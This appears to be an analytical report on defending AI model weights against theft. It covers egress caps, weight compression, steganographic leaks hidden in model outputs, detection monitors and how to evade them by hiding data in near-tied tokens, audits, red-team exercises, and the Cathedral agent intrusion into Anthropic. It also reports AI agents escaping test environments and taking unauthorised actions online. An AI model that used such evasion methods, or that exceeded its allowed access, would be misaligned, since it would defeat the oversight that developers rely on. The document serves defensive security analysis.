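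An image contains 50 times as much data as ten pages of text, so letting a model output images helps a thief more than 32-fold compression does. Brown and colleagues suggest producing images and speech on separate machines. The servers that hold the language model's weights would then send out only text, so their upload cap could be much lower.

The detection rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% a day cuts the chance of stealing the compressed weights through text from 83% to 15%. At the higher rate, the chance of stealing them through images is still 96%, because the theft ends before the defender has many chances to notice.

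The number of accounts matters just as much. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, stealing the compressed weights through text would take about 51 years. Customer identity checks, which companies usually run to prevent fraud and misuse, therefore also protect the weights.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps the chance of detection fixed however active the attacker is. A real attacker would probably be easier to spot with 200,000 accounts than with 2,000. The model also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on a hijacked server, which monitoring might reveal.

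### How far weights can shrink

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models still have to answer quickly. A thief doesn't need quick answers and can spend weeks repairing a damaged model after the theft. Brown and colleagues tested how much further a thief could therefore compress a model by storing its weights very coarsely and then retraining it briefly.

The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. Before compression, it scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%. After it was compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained on about 0.01% as much text as in its original training, it scored 54.9%. At 0.58 bits per weight, it scored 48.4%.

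The larger Qwen2-7B's score fell further, from 70.5% to 65.5% at about 3 bits per weight and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits. It received only a twentieth as much retraining, so the tests don't show whether its size or the shorter retraining caused the larger drop.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. Their evidence is how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is not the same as how well the compressed models worked. By that measure, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 could shrink 160-fold, but they did not run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models. The size they assume for GPT-4 is more than 250 times that of the largest model whose test scores they report.

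The 32-fold compression in the worked example leaves half a bit per weight, which is slightly more compression than the strongest setting with reported scores. The 1.15-bit result, which kept nearly all of the small model's performance, is about 14-fold compression. With 14-fold compression, the formula estimates that stealing the model through text would take about 430 days and have a 65% chance of success, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the 32-fold figure.

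A developer that already serves its model in compressed form should also assume a smaller file when setting the cap. If the server holds 4-bit weights, the file is a quarter of the size assumed here, even before a thief compresses it further. A safe cap has to be based on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

### Defences inside the weights

Brown and colleagues tried making weights harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns, so they trained a small model with a penalty for similarities between rows of its weights. This made compression only 3–10% harder. At best, it would extend the 187.5-day theft by about 19 days.

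Another approach is for the server to switch regularly between versions of the weights that differ but produce the same answers, so that pieces stolen at different times won't fit together. However, a thief can convert the pieces back to a common form. The researchers showed that this took little computation for a single layer of a small model, though recovering all the layers at once was much harder. Adding random noise to the weights made the conversion less accurate, but they expect a skilled attacker to filter it out.

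They were most positive about forensic watermarks, tiny changes to the weights that record where and when a copy was made. Adding a 128-bit mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the full mark was still readable after a short round of further training.

A watermark helps to trace a theft but doesn't prevent one. It could show which data centre a leaked copy came from, which would narrow an investigation. But the developer needs the stolen weights to read the mark, and a thief who runs the model privately may never reveal them. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. They also report no test of whether it survives the heavy compression they expect thieves to use.

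### Running the model again to find hidden data

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The server then picks one using numbers that look random but come from a starting value called a seed. If a second server uses the same model, prompt and seed, it should pick the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of those tokens.

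Rinberg and colleagues (2025) use this to check answers:

1. The system that passes answers to customers logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, well-protected server runs the model again on a random sample of them.
3. It scores each token by how likely an honest server was to pick it.
4. The security team investigates suspicious results, and can slow down or block the accounts involved.

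The two runs don't match perfectly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order. This changes the rounding slightly, which can change the token chosen when two are almost tied. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper on the scoring method, shows that a shared seed still makes the process nearly deterministic. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues (2025), only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible choice, so a careful intruder has to hide data in those tokens.

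Checking an answer takes less server time than generating it, because the second server can process the finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. The second server also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

The researchers tested four open models. On the largest, with 30 billion weights, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing text's capacity, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. If stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model would otherwise take a day, it would take more than 200 days.

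That comparison assumes an intruder who could otherwise fill every answer with stolen data. Brown's attacker is already limited to about five bits per word, so the gain is smaller. At 0.5% of roughly 16 bits per token, and four tokens for every three words, stealing the compressed model through text would take about 23 years instead of 187.5 days. That is still a 45-fold slowdown, but only for text, since the tests did not cover images or speech.

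### Two false-positive rates

Rinberg and colleagues (2025) report their false-positive rate as less than 10^-2 (1%) in the abstract but as 10^-2 % (0.01%) in the list of contributions. They probably meant the lower figure, because the paper's graphs show the rate in per cent.

The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.01% would put at least one false flag in about 5% of 500-token answers, and a rate of 1% would do so in more than 99% of them. Even the lower rate is too high for a system that raises an alarm at every flag. The researchers leave it to each company to decide how to combine the scores.

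For the method to be secure, the intruder must also be unable to alter the logs, tamper with the checking server, choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. If the intruder can send out answers that never reach the log, the checks will not detect them.

### Watching continuously

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) addressed how to combine scores. They first tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that Rinberg's method rates as dangerous. It raised an alarm in 98–100% of harmless sequences of 250 answers. Even the lower false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about seven false flags per sequence, because 250 answers from the 30-billion-weight model contain about 70,000 tokens.

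Their own monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer, the score can rise if unexpected tokens are appearing more often than in normal traffic, especially where there was no near-tie to explain them. Otherwise it stays the same or falls. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is mathematically guaranteed to be 1% or less, no matter how long the monitor runs.

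This guarantee holds only while the model, hardware and mix of prompts resemble those used to set up the monitor. The company also has to be sure that nobody was already hiding data during setup, because the monitor would then treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

Against an intruder who didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in every test sequence, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed could hide data only in near-ties. The monitor then always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B, but never caught one of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B produces more harmless mismatches, which make leaks harder to detect.

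If each token leaks 0.030 bits, even Brown's attacker with 200,000 accounts would need about 60 years to steal the compressed weights. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such low rates "do not prevent the exfiltration of small secrets".

Rinberg and colleagues (2025) describe an intruder who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a separate backup service, then needs only a small decryption key from the main environment. The backup service therefore needs its own egress limit, and the key should stay in hardware that never releases it.

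Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both detection papers. This suggests that Anthropic is interested in the method, but not that the company uses it.

### Links between training clusters

Egress limits work best in a data centre that sends out short answers. They work less well when several sites train a model together, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. If a site training a 1,000-gigabyte model sends an update of that size every hour, a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would stop the training, but a cap high enough to allow it would also let a thief take the whole model in an hour.

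*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses similar caps as a way to prevent small groups of chips from training a large model together. A cap that stretches each data exchange between groups to ten hours might be enough for that, but it would be far too high to protect weights, since a thief would also need only ten hours to copy them. Better compression weakens both kinds of cap.

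The developer could exempt the link between its sites from the limits on outgoing traffic and encrypt it. Encryption prevents someone who taps the cable from reading the data, but an intruder who controls a machine at either end can still use the link. The other site then needs equally strict limits on its own outgoing traffic, or the intruder can send the weights there first and then out from there.

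Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each weight enclave in a single building and banning direct network links between enclaves. Data too large for the cap would travel on encrypted drives. They suggest that sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but admit that training across distant sites may be infeasible. Few companies would accept these limits today, and the draft is meant to defend against the strongest attackers, which Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes from its scope.

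Even a developer that trains in one place has to copy finished models to the data centres that serve customers. Each copy needs a temporary exception to the cap. If the exception covers only one destination and ends when the transfer does, an intruder has much less chance to use it than if engineers leave the cap switched off for a week.

### Drives and ideas

Brown and Rinberg both exclude from their models a thief who carries the weights out of the building. A pocket-sized 4,000-gigabyte drive could hold the whole example model, and with 14-fold compression the weights would fit on a memory card.

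To stop people carrying data out, a company can disable ports, restrict who enters the server rooms and search people as they leave. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the most secure areas, and require two people to be present. But they also plan to move large files on drives, so guards need a reliable way to tell which drives are allowed to leave. Encryption protects a stolen drive only if the thief can't also get the key.

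Algorithmic insights are the hardest to contain because they need almost no bandwidth. By Brown's figures, one account can receive 24,000 hidden bits a day, or about one page of plain text. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed weights would take 200,000 accounts 16 years, while stealing a one-page description of a new training method would take one account one day. The recorder hidden in OpenAI's meeting room didn't even need a network. A bandwidth cap low enough to stop such a small leak would also stop customers from using the model.

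## Outside consultation, audits and public reporting

A developer can calculate how long a theft would take under its egress limit and still lose the weights through a link that nobody counted. Its own staff are badly placed to find that link, because they drew up the list of vectors, chose which attackers to plan for and installed the controls. Outsiders can catch several kinds of mistake:

- **Missing vectors.** Until April 2026, Anthropic didn't treat its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. Someone who had worked at a data-labelling vendor might have asked about them.
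- **Wrong assumptions about attackers.** A team may assume that every intruder starts outside the network or is a person. OpenAI's own agents, which broke into Hugging Face, fitted neither assumption.
- **Controls that exist only on paper.** OpenAI had chosen a setting that would have blocked the poisoned TanStack packages, but two devices had not yet received it.

A reviewer with the right experience can spot a missing vector by reading the list, but needs access to the machines to find a documented control that has not been put in place.

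### Anthropic's consultation

Anthropic drafted its ASL-3 threat model internally, then consulted outside partners, and planned to revise it regularly. Starting from a draft saves time because the partners can critique specific entries, but it can also narrow their thinking. Partners who are given six vectors may correct those six without looking for others. A company can reduce this effect by asking each partner for their own list before showing them the draft.

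Anthropic published a summary of its six vectors but not the full threat model. It also didn't publish the partners' objections or any changes it made in response, so readers can't tell whether the consultation made a difference.

### How RAND consulted its experts

RAND has described its own consultation in much more detail. For their 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 experts in security engineering, AI research, AI safety, hardware and software security. They worked in this order:

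1. Before meeting, the experts filled in a structured assessment of what each class of attacker could do and how well each security level would work. They also noted where they disagreed with the draft.
2. In May 2025, RAND held a workshop in San Francisco. Ten experts attended in person and ten contributed separately. They discussed what counts as an algorithmic insight, who could steal one, and which controls would meaningfully reduce the risk.
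3. RAND interviewed participants to clarify and expand on what they had said.
4. The researchers sorted the notes and transcripts by theme and combined them with the experts' ratings.
5. Participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum commented on the draft framework. They looked for missing or redundant vectors, wrong descriptions and controls placed at the wrong level.

Asking for ratings before the workshop was a sensible choice, because it recorded each expert's opinion before a confident colleague could change it.

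This kind of consultation is good at finding omissions. Suppose a draft lacks an important vector and each of 20 experts independently has a 5% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The real chance would be lower because experts with similar careers tend to overlook the same things. Adding one person from an unrelated field, such as a former private investigator, could therefore help more than adding several security engineers.

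Expert judgement can also establish that an attack is feasible. One person who has seen it work is enough, even if 19 others are doubtful. But the share of experts who call an attack feasible isn't its chance of success, and it is only a rough guide to what their profession thinks. If 14 of 20 randomly sampled experts call an attack feasible, the share of their whole profession that agrees could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. RAND's experts weren't a random sample, and the majority of a profession can be wrong anyway.

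The experts were also judging companies in general, so they could not know whether a particular developer had left a key on a test server. Their ratings date from more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the experts may have underrated what a small group of attackers can now do.

### What an audit can answer

Many companies have an outside auditor examine their security and offer customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence.

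In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on controls that a company has described. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it has a working process for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them.

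The company largely decides which systems these auditors examine, so it could hold both documents even if no auditor had ever looked at the cluster that stores its weights.

Other checks answer different questions. The table applies each of them to two-party control.

| Check | Question it answers | Applied to two-party control |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | Does the company manage security risks in an orderly way? | Has someone decided who may approve access, and does anyone review that decision? |
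| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Did the controls operate as the company described? | Does a sample of requests show a second person's approval? |
| Design audit | Would the controls stop the expected attackers if they all worked? | Can an administrator, or a program with permanent access, avoid the approval? |
| Test of a control | Does it work on the real system? | Does the system refuse a request that nobody has approved? |
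| External review of a risk report | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | Does the control justify the claim that theft is unlikely? |

An audit based on samples can miss a problem. If staff skipped the second approval for 20 of 1,000 requests, a random sample of 25 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor who samples from the list of requests will also miss any engineer who read the weights without filing a request. Auditors do better to start with the storage system's record of who read the files, then look for a matching request for each read.

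In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to "broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a similar standard for managing AI. This describes the programme's design, and Anthropic didn't name an auditor there or identify any audited systems.

Employees can also expose controls that exist only on paper, since they are often the first to know that a rule has stopped working. In March 2026, Anthropic published a policy that gives staff more ways to report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including informal inquiries. The policy is also meant to protect staff from retaliation.

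### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under version 3 of the policy, in force since February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally.

The new policy also changed what an auditor could check. Earlier versions combined a general goal for ASL-3 security with a list of required controls. Anthropic dropped the lists as "overly rigid" and kept the goal of making the weights highly protected against most attackers. An auditor can use a list to find missing controls, although the list may go out of date. With only a goal, the auditor first has to decide what "highly protected" means.

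About three of the February report's 104 pages deal with model weight security. Anthropic lists the same six attack vectors as in 2025, ten notable controls, and the attackers it does not claim to stop. It says that defending against states and sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

In the appendix, Anthropic also describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", but it keeps the egress limit secret. It claims only that the limit makes large thefts slower and easier to detect.

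The appendix lists Anthropic's controls but gives no test results, count of exceptions or figures for how quickly staff detect intruders, so readers don't learn how well the controls work. Anthropic also redacted the entire preceding appendix, including its title, for public safety.

The latest full report came out in August 2026 and is 186 pages long. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop the state attackers and sophisticated insiders it excludes. Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because AI is improving faster than defences. Its own safeguards make a stolen copy more attractive by making the hosted model harder to misuse.

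*Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary by Mowshowitz, gives 15 July as the cut-off date for the report's contents. Those contents therefore predate the October intrusion in which Cathedral's agent found a way into Anthropic's internal systems.

### External review of the reports

Anthropic does not promise an outside review of every Risk Report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the company as saying it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, has been able to request a review. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Next Web reported that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report.

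METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's researchers had access to some unpublished material. Their *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support the argument, though this doesn't mean that the risk was high.

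METR (2026) reviewed only that section, and the appendix on weight security appears to have had no equivalent public review. A reviewer could ask, for example, why Anthropic believes its ten controls stop "most" non-state attackers, since it gives no evidence.

### The auditors due by 31 December

In September 2026, technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against unintended system access among the accord's terms. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

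Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety", in the White House's words (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By then, each is also to announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment, so that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies should have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

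This wording covers what models do but not who might steal them. An auditor who followed it closely would ask whether a developer's agents could escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did, but wouldn't have to ask whether a criminal gang could copy the weights. Some of the audit would still be relevant to theft, because narrow permissions, separate network zones and good logs help against intruders as well as agents. But the auditor could leave out visitor control, bribery, hardware suppliers and cloud partners' staff.

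### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessments cover model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

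*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and adds that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. If that is right, a company can meet its pledge without letting anyone examine how well it protects its weights.

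Anthropic has given six METR researchers broader access, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The researchers can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication. These assessments could cover weight security.

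So far, though, the published work has covered other topics. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI speeds up the company's research. Another partner, the consultancy Accenture, will test models, their alignment and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

As of early December 2026, neither company has announced an embedded assessment that clearly includes theft of the weights by outsiders. Adding it would also mean bringing in different people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in assessing frontier models' capabilities as a requirement, but someone can have that expertise without ever having tested a company's network.

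Anthropic also wants its evaluators to be independent and to hold no equity in the company. Funding is harder to keep independent. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to common standards, while embedded evaluators have no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

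### How much to publish

A complete threat model would be useful to an attacker because it shows which routes the defenders consider weakest. But some controls depend on secrecy much more than others. Two-party control works even if everyone knows about it, while a decoy key is useless once an intruder can recognise it. An egress limit is in between, because an intruder who knows the exact limit can stay just below it, but the theft will still take years if the limit is low enough.

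Another reason for AI developers to keep monitoring weaknesses secret is that a future model might learn from them how to avoid the monitoring. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring from the public August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

But a company can use the same argument to hide an embarrassing gap, and the public can't tell when this happens. A company may also redact for other reasons. In METR's assessment of research speed, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. It said it was protecting information that could "accelerate other AI developers", which is a concern about competitors rather than intruders.

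Readers know about those redactions because METR had the right to disclose them. METR could also say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The company could still redact anything that wasn't already public. In October, Anthropic had described narrower categories of redactable material for METR's embedded team, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, but the assessment may have had separate terms.

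A similar arrangement would suit weight security. An outside security firm could read the full threat model, including the redacted caveats on Anthropic's controls, and test whether the controls work. It could then publish its verdict and say whether anything withheld would change a reader's mind. The public would learn a lot from the firm's name, the date, the systems it examined, the share of exceptions that staff closed on time, and the number of earlier findings still open, and these details would be of very little use to an attacker.

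Delaying publication can also reduce the conflict. OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixing problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Once the company has fixed a flaw, describing it helps attackers much less. The delay needs a firm end date, or the company could postpone both the repair and the publication indefinitely. A delay is less useful for weaknesses that would take years to remove, such as dependence on a cloud provider's staff.

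Every outsider who holds a copy of the threat model is another target for people who want to steal it. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to read the documents on its own premises and laptops, but it could then monitor what they read, which may discourage employees from telling reviewers about problems.

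## Red-team exercises and what they can show

In a red-team exercise, a developer hires people to attack its real systems within agreed rules. The exercise can show whether an intruder could get the model weights without requesting them. An auditor could confirm that a second person approved every request and still not know this.

### Setting up an exercise

The red team needs an objective it can reach without doing harm. Stealing the real weights would create the kind of uncontrolled copy the company fears, so staff place a stand-in file beside them, containing a marker the team can report to prove it read the file. The stand-in needs the same permissions as the weights. If it sits in a folder that more people can open, the team may reach it by a route that doesn't lead to the weights.

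Stealing a file of a few kilobytes shows only that a path to the storage area exists, because a file that small will pass under any cap on outgoing data. To test the cap, the company can fill a 1,000-gigabyte file with random data and let the red team try to get it out.

The rules for a red-team exercise list the systems the team may attack and the methods it may use. Companies normally forbid threats against staff and anything likely to interrupt service to customers. The team also needs a contact who can stop the exercise, and instructions for what to do if it finds a real intruder.

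A company that uses AI agents as red-teamers needs network rules that block everything except the agreed targets, because written boundaries aren't enough. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models reached the internet because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and later attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions online.

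A team that starts outside the company tests the whole path, but it may use up its budget getting in. Many companies therefore also run exercises in which the team starts with an ordinary employee's laptop and account. They assume that some attacker will eventually get that far.

Only a handful of people should know about the exercise, and none of them should be responsible for answering alarms, because defenders who know the dates watch more closely than usual. When the defenders raise an alarm, the organisers have to decide how soon to tell them it is a drill. Telling them immediately can save them a night's work, but then the exercise doesn't test how they respond.

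### Measuring detection and response

Suppose a team starts from an employee's laptop on day 0, reads the stand-in on day 8 and begins sending it out on day 9. An alarm goes off on day 11, and staff cut the connection six hours later.

The company could report a time to detection of eleven days from the start or two days from the beginning of the transfer. The two-day figure is more relevant to the egress limit. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, about 23 of the 1,000 gigabytes got out. The eleven-day figure shows how long the intruder had to read messages and documents, which matters more for the theft of algorithmic insights.

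Average detection times can also mislead if they leave out the exercises in which defenders never noticed the red team. Imagine five exercises of 30 days each, in which defenders noticed the team after one, two and three days, and twice not at all. The average over the three detected exercises is two days. If the company counts the other two as 30 days, the minimum possible, the average is more than 13 days.

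The number of paths a red team finds also needs careful interpretation. Two paths that share no step are a worse result than five that all use one forgotten service key, because revoking that key closes all five.

### Four ways to test

| Test | What the testers do | Do the defenders know? | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Look for as many flaws as possible in an agreed system | Usually | Which flaws to fix |
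| Red-team exercise | Pursue one objective by any permitted route | Only a few people | Whether a path exists, and how soon anyone notices |
| Joint exercise | Try one technique at a time alongside the defenders | Yes | Which techniques raise no alarm |
| Bug bounty | Look for flaws at any time, for a reward | They know about the programme, but not who is testing | Which flaws a large crowd of outsiders can find |

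A penetration test can list 40 flaws without showing that three of them together form a path to the model. A red team may find that path and ignore the other 37 flaws, because it needs only one route.

Joint exercises, often called purple teaming, are the quickest way to improve detection. A tester copies a key from a laptop, for example, and the defenders look for a record of it. If they find none, they change the detection rule and the tester tries again the same afternoon. These exercises can't measure how well defenders respond to an unexpected attack.

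Financial regulators have set some of the most detailed public rules for red-team exercises. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act and its 2025 technical standards, selected financial firms must undergo a red-team exercise called "threat-led penetration testing", normally every three years. Threat intelligence specialists first work out who would plausibly attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on live systems for at least twelve weeks without the defenders' knowledge, and afterwards the two sides review the attack together. The rules don't cover AI developers as such, but a developer could borrow the first step and take the attackers from its own threat model. Each exercise would then test a specific claim, such as that the developer is protected against a criminal gang.

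### What Anthropic publishes about its exercises

Developers publish very little about these exercises. In its May 2025 account of the six vectors, Anthropic writes one sentence about red-team exercises, saying it used them to simulate attacks and "discover control oversights". Further on, it says that outside penetration testers and red-teamers regularly probe its infrastructure and products for weaknesses that could compromise the weights.

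The ASL-3 Security Standard calls for periodic, broad and independent tests by well-known experts recognized in competitive challenges. Success in such contests is good evidence of technical skill, but weaker evidence of the patience needed to stay hidden in a company's network for months.

Anthropic doesn't say how many exercises it ran, when they took place, where the teams started or whether any team reached the weights. It also doesn't describe any of the oversights the teams found. From this account, a reader can't tell how often the red teams succeed. Anthropic did say that it wanted to bring in outside testers more often and to shorten the time it takes to discover a new risk and deal with it. It could publish that time without helping an attacker much.

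The word "red-teaming" is also ambiguous because AI companies use it for attempts to make a model give harmful answers. Anthropic's "extensive red-teaming" in the same document refers to tests of the classifiers that block such answers. Those tests have no bearing on theft. Bug bounties divide in the same way. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for misuse and safety problems, separate from its existing one for security flaws.

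### How a finding changes the threat model

A red team's finding can add a vector to the threat model, change a score, or show that a control deserves no credit until someone repairs it. The earlier illustrative calculation put the yearly chance of theft at about 1.4%. Suppose that an exercise now turns up three surprises, with equally invented numbers:

- The team gets in through a meeting-transcription service that nobody had listed as a way in. Analysts give it a 6% chance of letting an attacker in each year.
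- From there, the team reaches the stand-in more easily than expected, so analysts raise the chance of reaching the weights from 20% to 35%.
- The egress alarm works, but it goes to a mailbox that nobody reads. Without credit for the alarm, the chance of getting a full copy out rises from 30% to 60%.

| Threat model | Entry | Reaching the weights | Getting them out | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
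| Before the exercise | 22.9% | 20% | 30% | 1.4% |
| With the new vector | 27.5% | 20% | 30% | 1.7% |
| With the revised score as well | 27.5% | 35% | 30% | 2.9% |
| With the alarm's credit withdrawn as well | 27.5% | 35% | 60% | 5.8% |

The transcription service adds the least to the total, though it would probably get the most attention in the meeting afterwards. The unread mailbox doubles the total and takes almost no effort to fix. The developer should count the alarm as a defense again only after a retest in which somebody responds to it, and should check where its other alarms go.

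The new scores remain rough. One success in one attempt proves that a path exists, but at 95% confidence the success rate could still be as low as 5%.

### What a bug bounty leaves out

Anthropic runs its bounty for security flaws through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers. In May 2026 Anthropic closed its separate programme for reporting vulnerabilities and sent researchers to the bounty instead. The bounty rules that Anthropic published that month leave out much of its own list of vectors:

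| Anthropic's vector | Position under the bounty rules |
|---|---|
| Employee devices | No phishing or other social engineering |
| Supply chain | No hijacking of software dependencies |
| Physical attacks | No physical intrusion |
| Cloud-hosted infrastructure and services | Mostly covered, but no denial-of-service attacks |
| Privilege escalation | Software flaws covered, but no insiders and no takeover of other people's accounts |
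| Exfiltration | No downloading or keeping of data |

These exclusions are sensible, since companies don't want to reward strangers for breaking into their offices. But the exclusions mean that a year without serious bounty reports is evidence mainly about internet-facing systems. Researchers are also allowed to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it. They can combine several flaws to show how serious the result is, but they can't move through the network to see how far they would get.

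In return, researchers get a safe harbour, which HackerOne defines as protection from legal action for good-faith research. Anthropic's version applies only if the company decides, in its sole judgement, that the researcher tried in good faith to follow the rules.

### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, this arrangement led to a public quarrel between Anthropic and Cathedral, a startup founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems with AI agents and wrote a draft report, which The Washington Post described on 26 October.

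Anthropic says that the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. They then turned to the software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and administration, and the agents found ways into it within twelve hours. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the twelve hours don't include the days of failed attempts.

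*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic's Business Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) adds that some of those messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records. It said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

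Anthropic's statement about detection is reassuring but vague. Its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and "we shut off their access the same day", according to a spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). It is unclear whether "the same day" means the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report. Anthropic's defenders did well if it was the day of the alert, but if it was the day of the report, the earlier alert may have led to nothing. The statement doesn't include the time to detection or the time to response, both of which a planned exercise would have recorded.

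Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. Neither side has publicly named the software vendors or described the flaws. As of early December, Anthropic's *Security* page, which lists the company's security announcements, had no entry between 8 October and 2 December.

### The dispute over rules and severity

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its activity. Cathedral said that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice, and had informed both Anthropic and the vendors.

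The bounty rules of May 2026 require researchers to report any data they accessed by accident, so omitting any would be a breach. Researchers also may not deliberately open the contents of communications, which certainly include Slack messages and meeting transcripts. But it is unclear how much the agents opened. Chowdhary writes that they reached the information, while Le Monde Informatique describes it as potentially accessible. System logs could settle this, but neither company has published any.

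It is also unclear whether the programme covered outside vendors' software. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded any system that a third party owns or operates, even at an Anthropic web address. The May 2026 list of exclusions omits this restriction, and the rules mention a discretionary $100 reward for flaws that third parties fix with Anthropic's help. Either way, Anthropic's permission would not cover servers that belong to somebody else. However, Anthropic's reported complaint is about incomplete disclosure, not the choice of target.

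The two companies also disagree about how serious the findings are. Cathedral called them a "wake-up call for every company in America". An unnamed Trump administration official told The Washington Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, Chinese hackers might not be far behind. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

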